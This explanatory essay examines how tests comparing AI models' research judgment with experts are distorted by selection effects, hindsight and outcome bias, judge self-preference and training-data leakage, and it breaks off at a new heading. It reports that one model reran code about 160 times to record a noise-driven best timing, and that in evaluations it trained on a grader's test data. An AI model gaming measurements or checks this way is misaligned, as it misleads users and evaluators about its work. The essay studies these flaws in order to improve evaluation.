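# Testing whether AI models judge research directions better than experts: selection effects and hindsight bias

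## What it means to say a model judges research better than experts

Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to choose which problems, directions or experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how staff at the AI company use its model, Claude, describes how people usually develop this ability. A new employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, a more experienced one receives a goal and works out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

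Since 2025, several groups have tested whether large language models have this ability too. In many of these tests, the tester finds a decision point, a moment in a research project when more than one next step was open, and collects one choice from the model and one from a human expert. The tester then uses a judge or a later result to decide which choice was better. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its choice was better. Some testers have reported win rates above one half against expert researchers, while others have found that models perform close to chance. A win rate alone is hard to interpret because "research judgment" covers several abilities and testers can build the comparison in many ways.

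### Four abilities under one name

Suppose Ines runs a small plant laboratory that raises tomato seedlings, and one March a third of the seedlings in one greenhouse die. She first has to decide whether to study the deaths at all. She could throw out the trays, start again and spend the season studying fruit that rots in storage, a problem that may cost growers far more. To choose a problem, she has to think of the possibilities herself and weigh them, which requires knowing what growers need and what other laboratories are already doing.

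She decides to look into the deaths and has to choose the next experiment. Two causes seem likely, a fungus in the potting soil or salt in the irrigation water. She can try to grow fungus from the dead roots, measure the salt, or move the surviving trays elsewhere and watch them. She has only a few options, all readily available, and the right one depends on details of this greenhouse.

In the autumn Ines applies to a growers' association for money. The association's committee must rank twenty applications. Ranking proposals means choosing among other people's ideas, and the committee knows each idea only from the few pages its author wrote, so a clear writer with a middling idea may do well.

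By then the laboratory has identified a fungus and plans a trial with 200 seedlings in steamed soil and 200 in soil that contains a biological fungicide. Before the trial starts, a colleague bets that more seedlings will survive in the steamed soil. Predicting which method will work is the narrowest of the four abilities, because the question, the options and the measure are all fixed. The laboratory can check the prediction by counting the living plants.

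The abilities probably overlap, and a person who is good at one is often decent at the rest, but success at one does not establish another. Suppose that in March Ines thinks fungus and salt are equally likely causes. If she moves the trays to a clean greenhouse with fresh soil and different water, the seedlings have perhaps a 95% chance of recovering, whichever cause was at work. Seeing them recover would therefore leave her at 50% for each. Trying to grow fungus from the roots has only a 50% chance of a positive result, but if the method is reliable, either result would identify the cause. The move yields zero bits of information about the cause, while the root culture yields one. A model that excels at predicting which experiment will "work" picks the move, but Ines should pick the culture, because she has to decide whether to buy new soil or a water filter.

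Skill at one research task may not carry over to another. A model might forecast the soil trial correctly because its training data contained hundreds of published trials of steamed soil, but have nothing comparable to draw on when judging whether seedling deaths matter more than storage rot. Similarly, a committee member who ranks twenty applications well may never have had an idea worth funding.

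### The choices every test makes

Anyone comparing a model with Ines must decide which decisions to use, which humans to compare it with, what each side may know, and what counts as the better choice. Each of these can change the win rate a good deal even if the model stays the same.

Ines's notebook for the season might hold a hundred decision points. The tester could use all of them, draw thirty at random, or pick the interesting ones. The interesting ones tend to be those where something went wrong, so they are a poor sample of how she usually works.

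The expert baseline is the human performance that the model is compared with. It could come from Ines, who chose on a busy morning with the trays in front of her and her own budget at stake. It could also come from graduate students, or from five plant pathologists who each read a one-page summary and answer twenty such questions in an afternoon. Beating the students does not show that a model would beat Ines. The pathologists may do worse than she did simply because they never saw the greenhouse.

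The comparison can be unfair to either side if one has information the other lacks. Ines has an advantage because she smelled the soil and remembered a similar spring three years earlier, while the model gets only what is in the notebook. But the tester can easily give the model an advantage by accident. If the tester copies out the notebook up to 14 March and then asks, "Should she test the roots for the fungus?", the word "the" implies that there is a fungus. If Ines later published her findings, the model may also have been trained on the paper. Both are cases of temporal leakage, in which information from after the decision reaches the model.

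The test also needs a label, which is the recorded answer about which choice was better. The tester scores both the model and the experts against it. The label could come from a panel of pathologists or a count of surviving seedlings at the end of the season. It might also be a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for research value such as the number of citations to the resulting paper. The better choice on that morning in March can depend on the label, because moving the trays saves the most seedlings but is unlikely to earn any citations.

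### What goes wrong once the outcome is known

If the tester uses only the decisions that Ines later marked in her notebook as mistakes, her score will be poor whatever the model answers. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tester picked the cases in a way related to the result. The model may be better than Ines, but these cases cannot establish it, because an equally good colleague would also look better than her on them.

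Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose the roots did carry a fungus. A pathologist who read the notes in March would have put the chance of fungus at 50%. In June, knowing the answer, she remembers the damp weather and the musty smell and is sure she would have said 80%. If she is the judge, she will think poorly of any adviser who failed to suspect fungus.

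Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known when someone made it. It distorts the judge's grade for the decision, while hindsight bias distorts the judge's idea of the odds. Suppose Ines cultured the roots and found nothing. A judge who knows this may call the culture a wasted week, though it was sensible given the even odds and low cost. If she had bought new soil on a hunch and cured the plants by luck, the same judge might have praised her.

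These biases fall unevenly when an expert is compared with a model. Ines's choice has a visible result, but the model's rival suggestion, say to measure the salt first, has none because nobody carried it out. The result it would have produced, here the salt reading Ines would have got in March, is called its counterfactual outcome. A judge who lacks that reading compares Ines's disappointing result with a success that is only imagined. Ines may be able to go back and measure the water, but in much research the money has been spent or the opportunity has passed.

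A test on last year's notebook is retrospective because somebody already knows how the decisions turned out, even if the tester hides this from the model and the judges. In a prospective test, Ines and the model each write down a choice or a forecast in March, before anyone knows the outcome, and a third person keeps both until the results arrive. This prevents temporal leakage and stops people from misremembering their choices. But if the laboratory runs only the experiment Ines chose, the counterfactual outcome is still missing, because nobody has tested the model's suggestion.

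### Who chooses the direction at AI companies

The claim that models judge research better than experts matters in practice because AI companies already give models much of the work that follows a decision about what to pursue. Anthropic says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Choosing among those ideas then becomes the bottleneck. A company that believed its model chose better than its senior researchers would have good reason to hand over that choice too. Its staff would then give up one of the main ways they still steer the work, and if the belief rested on a faulty test, the company would also run the wrong experiments faster.

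One project shows which parts of research Claude could do well in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents, copies of the model that act on their own over many steps, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Two people working an ordinary week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the agents may have done better as much by trying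 more things as by choosing better ones. Anthropic says Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist when it has to choose goals.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports figures on what the company's researchers delegate to coding agents. It sorts the agents' output by a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research institute. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the findings. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction of agent output tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models write in).

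Counting tokens probably understates planning. A decision to drop a project fits in a sentence, while the code for one experiment can run to thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents made half the plans. Fortune (2026) described the finding as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, which is a stronger claim than token counts can support. However, two other parts of OpenAI's account also suggest that researchers hand off little planning. The company states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

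OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers had changed what they delegated between those months, so some of the rise may be a selection effect, with people learning which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that success ranged from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex code for running finished models. In interviews, which bear more directly on judgment, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's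 coding agent, had helped generate key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

Anthropic's figures measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which is different from how well Claude judges research. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a company estimate reported by The Rundown AI. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which Claude can do without having helped decide whether the task was worth doing. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the figures by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

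METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks examining the pace of Anthropic's AI R&D. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where research judgment matters least. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

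People disagree about how much research progress depends on the choice of direction. Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, and that a model without this skill is only a capable assistant. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On the company's conservative reading, Claude never acquires good taste in choosing problems, but research still accelerates because each person can direct more work. On its bolder reading, taste is another skill that models lack for a time and then gain.

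The bolder reading depends on tests of judgment, and the 2026 tests gave mixed results. In Anthropic's study of detours, moments when a researcher had gone off course, the next step proposed by the company's best model was judged better more often than the researcher's. On TASTE, a benchmark built from pairs of AI-safety proposals, the best model agreed with expert labels less often than human experts were estimated to. Both results can be true because the detour study concerns the next step in work already under way, while TASTE concerns the ranking of written proposals. The two also involve different humans and different kinds of labels.

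## Which decisions enter the test

The choice of decisions alone can reverse a test's result. In its June 2026 detour study, Anthropic ran the same comparison on two sets of moments from its researchers' work. Its best model won nearly two-thirds of the comparisons in one set, but its models won about a fifth in the other.

### Anthropic's detour study

Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in Claude Code, its coding tool. In each, a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as repeated crashes in a training run or a model's low benchmark score. Anthropic collected 129 detours, moments when the researcher chose a line of work that temporarily led the session off course. It then showed various Claude models only the work from before each detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether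 the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64%.

A Claude judge might be biased toward Claude's suggestions. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't always side with the model, but it could still have a milder bias, because nobody knows what an unbiased judge would have decided in those cases.

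Anthropic acknowledges the main limitation. It deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the result "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement". The company uses the researcher's choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time. This is reasonably sound because every model faced the same moments and the same human choices, so the selection helped all of them in much the same way. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence than either model's figure alone.

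Anthropic treats another of its measures the same way. It asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the company advises readers to compare models on the same code rather than focus on the absolute number.

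Even for comparing models, the detour set has weaknesses. A model that questions the current plan more often than its predecessor will probably win more detours, since the plan was wrong in those cases. The same habit would hurt it where the plan was right. Anthropic gives a single approximate figure for the models on the strong moments, so readers cannot tell whether the newer models improved, stayed the same or got worse there.

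The researchers were also working with Claude when they went off course. If Claude gave good advice and the researcher took it, no detour followed, so that moment never entered the set. The 129 moments are therefore ones at which the Claude model then in use had failed to prevent a mistake. If that model was Opus 4.5 in many sessions, its score of 51% is too low relative to later models' scores, and some of the rise in scores comes from how the company found the cases.

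The worst mistakes are probably missing as well, because a session counted only if it got back on track. That rule excludes researchers who followed a false lead to the end and those who dropped a good idea and never learned it was good.

News coverage left out most of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* said the 51% and 64% came from "difficult junctures" but didn't mention that Anthropic had picked those junctures because the researchers had made mistakes there. It also described the 51% as the share of cases in which Claude "matched" the human's judgment, which sounds like a rate of agreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explained that the 129 moments were suboptimal detours. But it omitted the company's caveat and the strong moments, and it put the result under a heading about Claude approaching human-level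 judgment.

### How far selecting on mistakes moves the win rate

A colleague exactly as good as Ines, the tomato researcher, would still look better than her on a test made up of her mistakes. Ines was tired, rushed or unlucky when she made them, and the colleague's ordinary choices would nearly always beat her worst ones.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Each of Ines's choices has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of her choices that are worse. Over all her decisions, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the model's choices has a rank *v* on the same scale, again the share of Ines's choices that are worse. If the model is as skilled as Ines, *v* is also spread evenly. If the two also choose independently, knowing Ines's rank on a given decision doesn't help predict the model's.

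The model wins when *v* is greater than *u*, which happens with probability 1 − *u*. A tester who keeps only Ines's worst fraction *f* of decisions has cases with *u* between 0 and *f*, and their average is *f*/2. So:

- on the human's worst fraction *f*, the equally skilled model wins 1 − *f*/2 of the cases;
- on the human's best fraction *f*, it wins *f*/2.

With *f* = 0.2, the model wins 90% of the cases from the bottom fifth and 10% of those from the top fifth. With *f* = 1, the tester keeps every decision and both formulas give 50%.

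A 50% win rate on a set of mistakes therefore doesn't show equal skill. If the detours had been the worst fifth of the researchers' decisions, and the model's choices had been independent of theirs, an equally good model would have won 90% of the time. A model that won 50% would typically choose about as well as the researchers did at the tenth percentile of their own decisions. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post about Anthropic's study, treats 50% as equal skill, concluding that at this level "a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's". It also puts Opus 4.7's win rate at 50%, which is nine points too low.

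The effect is smaller in real conditions. Some decisions are hard for everybody, so when Ines chooses badly, the model often does too. If the quality of both sides' choices follows a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, an equally skilled model wins about 78% of the cases from her worst fifth, compared with 90% if the choices are independent. The tester also cannot observe how good a choice was and has to pick cases by how they turned out. If half the cases were choices from her worst fifth and half were ordinary choices followed by bad luck, an equally skilled model choosing independently would win about 70%, or more if a judge who knows the outcome blames Ines for the bad luck.

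The reported win rates alone do not settle whether Mythos Preview chose as well as Anthropic's researchers. Suppose that the two were equally skilled, their choices were independent and the judge was accurate. A 64% win rate would then mean that the detours came from the worst 72% of the researchers' decisions, because 1 − 0.72/2 = 0.64. A 20% win rate would mean that the strong moments came from the best 40%. These shares add up to 112%, so the two sets would have to overlap, although one consists of mistakes and the other of good moves. At least one of the three assumptions must therefore be false. If the choices instead had a correlation of 0.5, the same win rates would fit equal skill, provided that the detours came from the worst 58% of decisions and the strong moments from the best 16%.

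### Putting the two sets back together

A better estimate of the overall win rate weights each set by how common its kind of moment is. Let *s* be the share of all decisions at which the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and assume for now that every other decision was strong. Then:

overall win rate = 0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) = 0.20 + 0.44*s*

The model reaches 50% only when *s* is about 0.68, which means the researchers went wrong at roughly two out of three decisions. The table gives other values and includes Opus 4.5, assuming that it also won 20% of the strong moments.

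| Share of decisions with room for improvement | Mythos Preview, overall | Opus 4.5, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 23% |
| 20% | 29% | 26% |
| 30% | 33% | 29% |
| 50% | 42% | 36% |
| 68% | 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 64% | 51% |

The columns also show how much smaller the improvement between models is across all decisions. If detours make up a fifth of decisions and scores on the rest did not change, a 13-point rise on the detours raises the overall score by less than 3 points.

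Anthropic does not report how many moments it searched to find its 129 and its 127, so nobody outside the company can calculate *s*. Whether professional researchers could be going wrong two-thirds of the time depends on how strict the standard is. By a loose standard, almost every decision has some room for improvement, and *s* could be very high. The 64% would then no longer apply, because Anthropic measured it on choices bad enough to take a session in the wrong direction.

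The formula also assumes that each set is typical of its kind, but people or models had to notice these moments and may have noticed the obvious ones first. It combines a figure for one model with an approximate figure for several, and sampling error adds several points of uncertainty to both figures.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic measured only mistakes and strong moves, and most research decisions are probably neither. Suppose 10% of decisions are mistakes, 20% are strong and 70% are middling. The model's win rates of 64% on mistakes and 20% on strong moves then contribute about 10 percentage points to its overall win rate. If it wins between 20% and 64% of the middling decisions, its overall win rate is between 24% and 55%. To reach 50% overall, it would have to win about 57% of the middling decisions.

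An adviser that is good at correcting detours could be valuable even with a poor overall win rate, because a wrong turn can lose a researcher a week, while a slightly better version of a sound plan saves an hour. But Ines does not know in March which of her decisions are detours. If she makes a hundred decisions, twenty of them improvable and the rest strong, and follows the model every time, the reported rates imply that she gets a better step about 29 times and no better a step about 71 times. For the advice to help overall, either the detours must do far more harm than the spoiled good decisions, or she needs some way to tell the two apart beforehand. Neither set of moments was designed to measure this.

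### Successes without a count of attempts

Many claims about AI models' research judgment start from a success that somebody noticed. A researcher reports that a model had an excellent idea and colleagues repeat the story, but nobody has counted the model's ideas that failed.

Suppose a model and a person are equally skilled at choosing a direction. If each has one try, the model wins half the time. If the tester lets the model try *k* times and compares its best attempt with the person's single try, the model wins with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), because each of the *k* + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best. With ten tries the model wins 91% of the time. A company may reasonably want to know what it can get from ten tries, particularly when they are cheap, but the 91% reflects the number of tries and how well the best one is picked as much as the model's judgment.

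Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an extreme case. A user asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments to get a favourable timing, most of which reran the same code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, then recorded 7.473, about two standard deviations below the usual result, as a new best. If measurement noise follows a normal distribution, a hundred identical runs have a 90% chance of producing at least one reading that low. Anyone who saw only the new best would think the program had improved.

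People also produce this effect unintentionally. In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic employees claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up on each claim, the contributions appeared to be real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, what had looked like autonomous discovery was the model reliably executing an approach that a person had specified. In others, credit became harder to assign once the company had looked at the full timeline.

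Some shrinkage of this kind was to be expected even if the employees' first impressions were right on average. Each impression combines the true size of a contribution with some error, and the contributions that impress people most tend to be those where the error favoured the model. If the true sizes and the errors are normally distributed and vary equally, a contribution that first looks two units better than average will turn out, on average, to be one unit better. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only positive claims, so it had little chance of finding contributions by the model that users had overlooked or credited to themselves. The follow-up is good evidence that early success stories are exaggerated, but weaker evidence of how much the model contributed overall.

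Collections of failures also need a count of the sessions without complaints. The 160 reruns come from a short list of examples that Anthropic found by searching internal reports of problems with Claude for representative cases that were easy to share. In another example, the user caught four factual errors in a single tutorial, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. These cases show in detail how the model goes wrong, which a win rate cannot do. But a search through complaints will always find failures, and the examples come without that count.

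### Filters that decide the gap

Testers often remove decisions that seem too easy, too hard or too ambiguous. Each removal can change the measured gap between the model and the experts, even when neither has changed.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of research proposals. In 40 pairs one proposal is clearly better, and the other 60 are close. Experts pick the better proposal in 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones, while a model does so in 80% and 55%. Over the full set, the experts score 71% and the model 65%, a gap of 6 points. A tester who keeps only the clear pairs would report a gap of 15 points, while one who drops them, perhaps because they seem trivial, would find no gap.

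It is reasonable to filter out close decisions, because when two proposals are nearly equal, the recorded answer is mostly noise, which pulls every score towards 50%. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the 92 pairs in TASTE, they kept only judgments that researchers had made with "strong" confidence, and they describe this as important for getting a benchmark on which people agree. The result then applies to pairs about which experienced researchers feel sure, but research managers spend much of their time on less certain choices.

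Filtering by difficulty is riskier when the humans in the comparison define the difficulty. Suppose experts choose correctly in 150 of 200 decisions, and a tester keeps the 50 they got wrong as the hard set. The experts score zero on that set, while a model that guesses at random between two options gets about 25 right and appears to have superhuman judgment. The same problem arises when a model defines the difficulty. If a tester drops every question that last year's model answered correctly, that model will score zero on the rest, and a new model can appear much better just because it makes different mistakes. A tester who needs hard cases can select them using a separate group of experts, or another model, that plays no further part in the comparison.

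Comparing a model with published research usually favours the humans. Published work shows the directions that people pursued, finished and thought worth writing up, so a test that compares the model's suggestion with a well-known paper's idea compares one attempt with the best of many. An equally skilled model that makes a single suggestion beats the best of *k* human attempts with probability 1/(*k* + 1). It would win 9% of the time against the best of ten groups and 2% of the time against the best of fifty.

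A test of rediscovery has a similar ceiling. Before the release of Mythos Preview, outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning task, and the model found four of the five key insights behind it. Opus 4.6 had found two. Anthropic notes that there was no direct human baseline for discovering these insights. The people who made the task would score five out of five because they already knew the insights on the list, and the model would get no credit for a sixth that they had missed. The model could also run only a limited number of experiments, so four out of five is probably a low estimate of what it could find. However, the task had a clear and fairly quick signal of success, which most research problems lack. The testers also noted that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, which a count of insights does not measure.

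### Drawing the decisions fairly

The remedy is an old method from survey research. The tester defines the full set of decisions before looking at any outcomes, samples from it at random, and records everything left out.

Defining the set of decisions requires a rule that someone could apply without knowing the outcome. "Moments when the researcher took a detour" fails because nobody can recognise a detour until later. "Every point at which the researcher started a new experiment" would work, and so would "the first decision after lunch on each working day". Ines might use every notebook entry that records a change of plan, but she would then miss the days when she considered changing course and carried on. Those are decisions too, and they are seldom recorded. A rule based on time, such as asking her on a fixed day each week what she plans to do next and why, captures them as well.

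AI companies already have large collections of research sessions to draw from. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 of them. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read the transcript of each interactive session and assign the session to one of nine kinds of work. The model labelled 14% of sessions as planning or exploring. When Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of what happened, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. A tester could use a similar classifier to list thousands of decision points, provided that the classifier reads each transcript only up to the decision. The list would still cover only the research that people bring to Claude, so it would miss choices made at a whiteboard, including many of the larger ones about what to work on.

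The simplest way to sample from the full list is to give every decision an equal chance of being picked. Drawing one decision from each session does not do this, because a decision in a session of 4 is ten times as likely to be picked as one in a session of 40. The tester can draw directly from the pooled list, or draw one decision per session and weight each result by the number of decisions in its session.

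A purely random sample may contain very few detours, which makes them hard to study. The tester can solve this with stratified sampling, which means sorting all the decisions into groups, drawing a set number at random from each, and weighting the groups by their true size. Sorting by outcome is acceptable here because the weights undo the distortion it introduces.

Suppose a research group made 600 decisions in a year, and a reader sorts them into 90 with clear room for improvement, 330 middling ones and 180 strong ones. The tester samples 50 from each category. The model wins 32 of the improvable decisions, 21 of the middling ones and 10 of the strong ones, or 42% of the 150 sampled. But each improvable decision in the sample represents 1.8 in the full set, each middling one 6.6 and each strong one 3.6. With these weights, the model wins about 232 of the 600, or 39%. The tester can publish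 both this overall figure and the 64% on improvable decisions. Anthropic could turn its detour study into such a test by sampling the middling moments and reporting how common each category is.

Researchers should draw the sample before any model has answered, ideally with a random seed that someone else holds. Otherwise they can easily replace an awkward case with a more suitable one and forget they did.

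Some decisions will still drop out. The transcript may be confidential or too long for the model to read, or the model may refuse to answer. A test report should give the number of cases at each stage and the reason each one was dropped, so that readers can judge how much the missing cases could change the result. Suppose a tester draws 200 decisions, 30 drop out, and the model wins 94 of the remaining 170, a win rate of 55%. The rate across all 200 would be 47% if the model had lost all 30 missing cases and 62% if it had won them all, so its lead is not secure.

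Exclusions need most care when they depend on what the model did. In two of the automated research tasks in the Mythos Preview tests, the model cheated in ways that Anthropic had not previously seen in these evaluations. It moved work outside the timed part of the program, and in a forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded every attempt that failed its validity checks from the final scores. Including those attempts would have rewarded cheating, but without them the score describes only the attempts that passed the checks, and someone who relies on the model gets the others too. Reporting the share of excluded attempts beside the score, or counting each one as a loss, would let readers take them into account.

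## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of the test

Even an unbiased sample of decisions can give a misleading win rate if knowledge of how they turned out leaks into the test. Suppose a tester uses Ines's notebook. The judge may have read its last page. The model may have been trained on her paper or found it with a search tool. The assistant who wrote up the options may have known about the fungus, and the pathologists in the expert baseline may have heard her describe the case at a conference. Some of these leaks help the model and others help the humans, so the tester can't assume they cancel out.

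### Judges who have seen the ending

Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. The size of hindsight bias depends on the material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that studies have found different effects with almanac questions, real-world events and case histories. Of these materials, a case history is the closest to a research decision written up for a judge.

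Many tests now use AI judges, and the evidence on whether they share these biases is mixed. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely each of two possible sequels was for 90 short everyday situations. In separate sessions, the models were told which sequel had happened and asked what they would have predicted without knowing. When the prompt told them to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave that sequel slightly lower probabilities than they had without knowing the outcome, so they showed no hindsight bias. Dropping that instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 percentage points and Gemini's, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.85.

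These shifts are small, but a whole research session gives a judge much more information than a one-line sequel does. It also shows why an option failed, and that reason is harder to set aside than the result alone.

The closest evidence on outcome bias comes from *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent chose between two tools, and a log showed that one of them was clearly more reliable. Nakayashiki assigned the result of the agent's choice, so the better tool could fail by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool for the next run. After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models tested switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, they switched 0.4% of the time.

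Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models showed the effect clearly, but it was small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. It was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect, so a judge with the same tendency would penalize bad luck more than it rewarded good luck.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Asking a judge where the researcher went wrong, for example, suggests that the researcher made a mistake. Nakayashiki's standard prompts asked for different things after a success and after a failure. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single prompt for both outcomes, which also allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%.

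In Anthropic's detour study, the Claude judge preferred the model on the detours and the researcher on the strong moments. It would have shown the same pattern if it had simply judged by the outcomes it saw.

### Judges who prefer their own kind

AI judges can also favour a model for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, although one small Llama model marked its own answers down. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges were probably responding to a style or way of reasoning that they shared with the answers they favoured, which remains visible when the names are hidden.

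Hiding the names is still worthwhile because labels cause a different bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that AI judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as AI, and answers labelled as expert over both. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping the human and AI labels shifted one judge's verdicts by 22%. When a model is compared with researchers, accurate labels could therefore favour the researchers, while shared style favours the model.

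A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from justified preference by comparing the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. Research decisions rarely come with gold judgments, but a tester can include some pairs in which one option is plainly worse, for example because it repeats an experiment that has already failed. In half of these pairs, the worse option should come from the judge's own family.

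### What the model learned in training

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date when its training data supposedly ends. If Ines published in June and the cut-off is in December, the model may have learned the answer from a review article or a supplier's advice to steam the soil, even if her paper was not in its training data.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's stated training cut-off is only a guideline. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it may not cover data added in later stages of training. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. This could have been a guess, because newspapers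 had discussed a visit in October. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody later adds information through the system prompt. Testers can also measure where a model's knowledge ends in practice. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes an audit that does this, which cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model.

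Telling a model to ignore what came later only partly solves the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions about events that had already happened, some before every model's cut-off and some after. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models did much better on the older events, as expected if they had learned the answers in training. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

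Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the leak. About 98% of the reasoning texts mentioned nothing after the permitted date, yet the forecasts were too good. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events in slightly fewer texts but had larger gaps.

Some of the remaining 52% may not be due to leakage, however. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cut-offs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. A model's training data legitimately includes more information about the months just before its cut-off, and this information becomes outdated as time passes. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone, however many there are, cannot separate this effect from leakage.

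They also show why a faint memory of the answer does so much damage. In their model, leakage moves an honest forecast *p* part of the way, *w*, towards the true outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wY*

The squared error then falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose that without the leak a model would give the steamed soil a 40% chance of winning Ines's trial, and it wins. The squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 100%, reaching 70%, and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. A test that scores only the model's choice is even more sensitive, because *w* = 0.2 is enough to raise the forecast to 52% and turn a wrong choice into a right one.

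If a model would have given the correct outcome a 90% chance without having seen it, leakage can improve the forecast very little. Leakage therefore helps most with surprising results, which are also where exceptional research judgment would show. Zhang and Stadie confirmed this pattern by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed from one copy's set. The copy that saw the outcomes gained about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

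### Search tools that look into the future

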